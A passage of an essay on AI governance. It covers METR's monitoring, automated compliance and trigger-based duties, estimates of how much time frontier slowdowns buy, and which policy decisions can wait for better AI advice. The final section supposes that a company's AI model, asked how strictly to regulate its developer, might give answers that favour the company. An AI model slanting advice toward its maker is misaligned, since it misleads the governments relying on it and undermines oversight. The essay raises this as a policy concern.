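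Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared METR's monitoring to bank supervision. The media scholar Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. The criticism is right about METR, which can do little more than publish its findings. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could punish the bank and still acted too late, so an AI regulator would need both the power to fine companies and deadlines that make it hard to delay fines.

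### Compliance by machine

Companies often object to new rules because of the cost. A developer might have to test each model for dangerous abilities, keep records, report incidents and show that it did all this. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to do many of these tasks cheaply and without supervision, which they call automated compliance. An AI agent could read a company's test logs, compare them with the rule, find that a required test is missing, run it and draft the report.

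Others expect the same trend. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) thinks AI will push compliance costs towards zero. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI systems are too complex and change too often for manual methods, so software will be the only feasible way to follow the rules.

Regulating early may burden companies for little benefit, but waiting may mean acting after the harm. To ease this dilemma, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, published in Lawfare, that a rule should depend on whether AI tools can reliably do the work of complying. For example, Parliament could pass a reporting duty now that takes effect when an official test shows that a tool can prepare an accurate report for under £1,000. Legislators would debate the duty in advance, and it would start without another vote. Small companies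 would benefit most, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance department over as many customers.

The proposal works best for paperwork duties. It is riskier for duties that protect against serious harm, because the danger may arrive before compliance becomes cheap. If a model could help someone make a virus in 2027 and a cheap compliance tool appeared in 2028, the rule would start a year late. A legislature could avoid this by having the duty start when compliance becomes cheap or when an evaluator finds the dangerous ability, whichever comes first.

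The companies that would have to comply are also among the most likely to build the compliance tools, so they could delay a duty by not building the tool it depends on. An independent body should therefore run the official test. Even a good tool can only check what the rule mentions and what the company recorded. Regulators will still need to inspect some companies in person, especially since companies will be able to produce thousands of pages of flawless reports for almost nothing.

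### How much time a slowdown would buy

Governments could also get more time if companies slowed down. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that has since collected 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but doesn't call for the slowdown itself. The letter's reasons are that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody can yet "deliberately pace" the whole industry.

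In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and host evaluators with access like an employee's. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

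Anthropic has adopted a smaller version itself. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

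Forecasters think these measures buy very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing for the AI Futures Project, gives the group's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is plausible because smaller-scale research continues, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put waiting periods into the project's model of AI progress:

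| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 37 days, to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before each new model helps with research | 126 days, to superintelligence |

During a wait, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so they lose only the difference in help between the two models. These losses add up over several generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar judgement with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models remain, 14-day waits would total 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. All these figures depend on modelling a process that nobody has observed, and the AI Futures Project expects faster progress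 than many experts do. If better models help research less than the project assumes, waiting for them would delay research even less.

A delay of 126 days (18 weeks) would hardly help a legislature, since an American rule takes four years on average and Ofcom will have needed about five for its scam advert rules. It would be more useful to evaluators, because it is longer than METR spent at Anthropic. More importantly, a compulsory wait would give evaluators time to test a finished model before the company starts using it to build the next. A slowdown would therefore help most where a government already has testers and the legal right to send them in.

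Lifland would go much further, pausing research on improving AI as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement, then resuming slowly if China refused. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. A domestic slowdown could provide enough time if the careful work needed takes a year or two, but if it takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China could.

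David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Audits and resident evaluators do cost a small company proportionally more, and a government with power to block training could use it against a leading company's rivals. But a wait that applies only to models ahead of the rest would mostly hold back the leaders, including Anthropic. Amodei also opposes two protections that an industry would normally want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

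Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had criticised Amodei's September essay for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that a company preparing to sell shares can't be relied on to restrain itself. Sacks and Karpf both have grounds for suspicion. To address both concerns, legislators should judge each measure by whom it would burden, and someone other than Anthropic should write the details.

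### Which decisions can wait for better advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments can't put off all their hardest decisions until AI advisers improve, even if the advisers will be much better in two years. They think advanced AI could help with many of the problems it creates, but that some problems will arrive before the better advisers do and some opportunities will have passed by then.

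Their argument suggests that a decision can wait if the choice will still be open later, waiting does little harm, and the better adviser is likely to be trustworthy. Detailed rules about who owns minerals on other planets can probably wait. The exact accuracy required of a benefits agent might wait too, if the ministry hasn't yet deployed one. With O'Keefe and Frazier's trigger, a legislature can write this kind of waiting into law by settling the principle now and leaving the starting date open.

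Decisions about who controls advanced AI can't safely wait for better AI advice. If one company or a small group of officials gained control of much stronger systems, they would get the better advice first and might not want to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some agreements are easier to reach early, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Two countries with even chances of leading in AI both gain from a promise that the leader will share the benefits. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree.

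Governments can't put off slow preparations either. An excellent AI adviser in 2028 might tell a government to inspect a company's internal models within a week. That advice would be useless if the government had no inspectors with security clearance, no secure computers for testing and no law giving the inspectors access. These would take years to put in place, and a government can tell without better advice that it will want them.

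The third condition, a trustworthy adviser, is hardest to meet for decisions about AI companies. A government that asks a company's model how strictly to regulate the company can't easily tell whether the answer is sound or just favors the company. Asking several companies' models wouldn't fully solve this, because every developer has an interest in lighter rules for the whole industry. Governments should therefore set rules on evaluators' access, the publication of test standards and penalties for hiding evidence now, while people can still work them out without much help from AI.
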